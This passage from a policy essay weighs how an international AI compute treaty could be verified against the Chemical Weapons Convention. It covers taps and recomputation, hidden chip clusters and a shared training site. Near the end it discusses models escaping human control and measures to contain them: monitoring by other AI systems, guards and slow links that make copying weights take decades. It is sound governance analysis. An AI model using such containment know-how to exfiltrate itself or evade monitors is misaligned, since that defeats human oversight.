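Answers given to customers are a harder case. A developer might train a new model in June on a million answers that its chatbot generated in March as ordinary inference. Inspectors could then add the compute from March to the new model's total, but only if someone had kept the records. They could not do this for text that the developer bought from another company or found on the web. Chemicals do not raise this problem, because sarin that a laboratory has used up does not later become new production.

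Rules that reserve computing for customers have the same problem. One example is the split of 80 per cent for customers and 20 per cent for research and development, suggested in Rodriguez and Cox's account of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A.

Inference can also be dangerous without feeding into training. A capable enough model could do AI research and find ways to train its successor with less compute. Scher and colleagues wrote that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter much. Models have improved a lot since then, so a treaty signed now could not rely on that judgement.

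### Checking what the chips do

The simplest way to tell training from inference relies on how much data the chips exchange. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on different pieces of the data and repeatedly combine their corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, one set of corrections takes up about a terabyte, even at one byte per parameter, while a 1,000-token answer to a customer takes up about 4 kilobytes. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest connecting the chips with slow cables, which would still allow inference but make training impractical with the methods of 2025.

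A treaty could require slow connections at most data centres and allow fast ones only at a few training sites. This would be closer to the Convention's single small-scale facility than anything in the MIRI draft. Like the Convention's ban on continuous production, it is a rule about equipment, and inspectors can check cables without reading anyone's data. A country could still replace the cables, but that would be slower and more visible than starting a program.

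The other main method is to check samples of the work:

1. The operator declares which model and software a group of chips is running.
2. A device on the network cable, called a tap, records what goes in and out.
3. Inspectors pick some of the recorded exchanges at random.
4. A separate computer runs the declared model on the same inputs.
5. Inspectors compare the results with the record.

If the chips were really training a different model, some of the recorded outputs would not match. Even a small sample can catch a large fraud. If an operator passes off 50,000 false outputs as ordinary answers, and inspectors check one output in 10,000, the chance that they miss all the false ones is:

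(1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.7 per cent

This assumes that every honestly reported answer matches its rerun exactly. In practice, chips can round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors have to tolerate some mismatches, which limits what they can prove, and more so as the tolerance grows.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from MIRI, combines this kind of recomputation with other safeguards. Inspectors would repeat the calculations on more than one kind of trusted computer, account for the chips' resource use, wipe the chips' memory, and disconnect the site's equipment from outside networks. The records could show which chip did each piece of work and when.

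Engineers have begun to test parts of such systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware company Amodo describes its pilot, which combines taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures.

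These are trials on a few racks, and much remains to be built. According to *Fides*, an open-source test version of one checking device, Amodo divided the engineering needed for Plan A's approach into 17 areas and rated only four as active and most of the rest as not started or not on track. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open problems, including whether a light signal in a fibre-optic cable will need amplifying after a tap splits it and whether factories can make enough taps in time. Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration that converts existing equipment to inference only.

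*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that most of the work in reinforcement learning is inference. Its author knew of no demonstration that had met the accuracy needed to slow training substantially.

Estimates of the time needed are fairly short, though. *Introducing Plan A* expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that countries could verify rules on training and running models in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The report makes pessimistic assumptions about politics and technology, and its scheme needs purpose-built checking devices there. Scher and colleagues expect secure controls built into chips to take two to five years to develop, and then more time to produce new chips or refit old ones.

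A treaty could take effect before the verification research is finished. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that physical inspections to confirm where the chips are could begin immediately, although they require access to the data centres. In the meantime, inspectors could stay at the sites full-time, and operators could shut down any chips that the inspectors were unable to check. Shutting down a large share of the world's AI services for two years would be very expensive, so governments have good reason to fund the research before they need it.

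### How accurate a national total would have to be

A per-run threshold requires inspectors to notice large training runs. A national ceiling also requires them to measure all the training in a country, and small errors would matter a great deal.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of top speed does about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If inspectors could show that 95 per cent of this was inference, the remaining 5 per cent would still be about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or six times a national ceiling of 10^25. They would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the site's work to be sure that it had not exceeded the ceiling by itself. In a country with a larger inference business, they would have to be even more precise.

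A strict ceiling on training compute would be harder to verify than the one-tonne limit in one respect. Training would be a small fraction of a country's computing, whereas the permitted stock is most of what chemical inspectors have to weigh. Slow network cables would help, because inspectors could assume that a site whose cables were too slow to train a large model contributed little or no training compute, and concentrate on the other sites.

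*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only broad quantities, such as a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to stop covert development. This is a serious objection to a ceiling that consists of a single national figure. Inspectors could partly answer it by building the total from detailed records of what each group of chips did, but verification would then depend mostly on those records rather than on the total.

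Detailed records can also expose secrets. A chemical inspector mostly sees vessels and stores, whereas an inspector with access to a data centre's traffic might see companies' training methods, patients' records or military plans. The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, which could seem unfair to countries that did not get the same treatment. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that any of this would remove the two governments' need to trust each other. They would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring devices and the people who settle disputes, and to believe that the other side would not use inspections for spying.

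Friedman is right about that, but the Convention has worked for decades without eliminating trust, since its inspectors also rely on declarations. The criticism is stronger on speed, because Plan A moves from prototypes to checks on about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing while much of the basic engineering has yet to begin.

### Small and scattered clusters

Everything so far concerns sites that inspectors know about. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find very large data centres from their size, electricity use and public reports, but that the smaller a data centre is, the harder it is to find. The times in this table again assume computing at 40 per cent of top speed.

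| H100-equivalents at a hidden site | How hard it is to find | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 9.5 months | 79 years |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could therefore finish a forbidden run in a month, but it would need eight years to match the largest runs of early 2026. Confining runs of that size to declared sites looks more promising than doing the same for chemical weapons production, because a secret nerve-agent plant can fit in an ordinary building. This advantage shrinks as better training methods let small sites do work that once required large ones.

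Distributed training further weakens a rule confining large runs to declared sites, because if a developer could spread one run across many small sites, inspectors would have no large site to find. Ordinary internet connections make this difficult. Sending one terabyte of corrections at 25 gigabits a second takes more than five minutes, so a run that needed 100,000 such exchanges would spend a year on them alone. But researchers have developed methods that need less communication, and these have no obvious limit to their improvement. The MIRI draft would restrict research on such methods. It also counts chips working on the same task as one group wherever they are, which makes a scattered run illegal but no easier to detect.

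The chip supply chain offers some protection against undeclared training runs because so few companies control it. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues. ASML makes all of the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory that AI chips use. Inspectors could therefore follow a new chip from the factory to a declared site. By contrast, many more firms make the ingredients for nerve agents, often for innocent reasons.

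To find chips that customers already have, governments could search sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres and require owners to report their chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. But they rely on governments to search honestly, and a government could hide chips, as Assad's government hid chemical weapons. Challenge inspections, which have never been tried, might expose them.

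Even 1.5 per cent could be a lot. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents (a round number for illustration), 1.5 per cent would be 150,000, which could do 10^24 FLOP in less than five hours if a country assembled them in one place. Assembling them would probably make them easier to find, so a careful government would scatter them and accept slower progress. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, and gain a decisive advantage. Plan A is meant to finish its work before then. The estimate depends on how fast training methods improve and how well the agreement keeps new discoveries from hidden projects, and nobody can predict either well over ten years. Plan A's commitment to making all AI research public could make it harder to keep discoveries from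 those projects.

### A single site for the whole world

The Convention allows each country one main plant for making Schedule 1 chemicals. A treaty could similarly allow each country one site for large training runs. This would make inspection easier, because any large run elsewhere would be illegal whatever its purpose. It would not end a race between the United States and China, since each could keep training models at its own site.

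Some proposals would therefore allow only one site, shared by all countries. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* considers a joint international project, with the same kind of development banned everywhere else. Each country's own ceiling for the largest runs would then be zero. Governments would have no national shares to argue over, and inspectors elsewhere would only have to look for forbidden runs, without adding up permitted ones.

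But a training run whose model could escape human control would be just as dangerous at a shared site as at a national one. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably follow human values, "including regulators or an international standards body".

Supporters can reply that the shared site removes a reason for taking the risk. A company that pauses a worrying run may lose its lead to a rival, while a project with no legal rivals can stop for a year and lose only time. Staff from several countries would also see the same warning signs, making them harder for one government to ignore. These effects make a reckless run less likely, but no safer if it happens. Scher and colleagues object mainly to starting such a project now. They see a place for a cautious, globally monitored one later, perhaps once researchers have spent years showing that they can solve problems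 of this kind.

Plan A addresses the danger differently, by trying to contain AI models inside data centres, an approach that applies to its many sites as well as to a single one. Guards would search people for storage devices, AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor the models, and outside connections would be so slow that copying a model over them would take decades. The contributor who introduced the plan accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, and the plan would pause AI development at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans until researchers had better methods.

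The slow connection would be hard to combine with serving customers. If copying a one-terabyte model had to take 20 years, a site could send out only about 1.6 kilobytes a second, enough for one 1,000-token answer every two and a half seconds. The limit would presumably have to exclude answers that inspectors had checked, or apply to much larger models. It would be easier to meet at a shared site that only trained models, since that site would not need to answer the public.

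A shared site would also have to be in some country, and its host could seize it. While seizing another country's small-scale chemical facility would yield only reaction vessels with a capacity of a few hundred litres, a host that expelled the inspectors from the world's only large training site would gain the most capable model and the chips to improve it. Its rivals would have nothing comparable. The United States and China would each have reason to refuse a site on the other's territory, and a third country would have to convince both that it could resist either.
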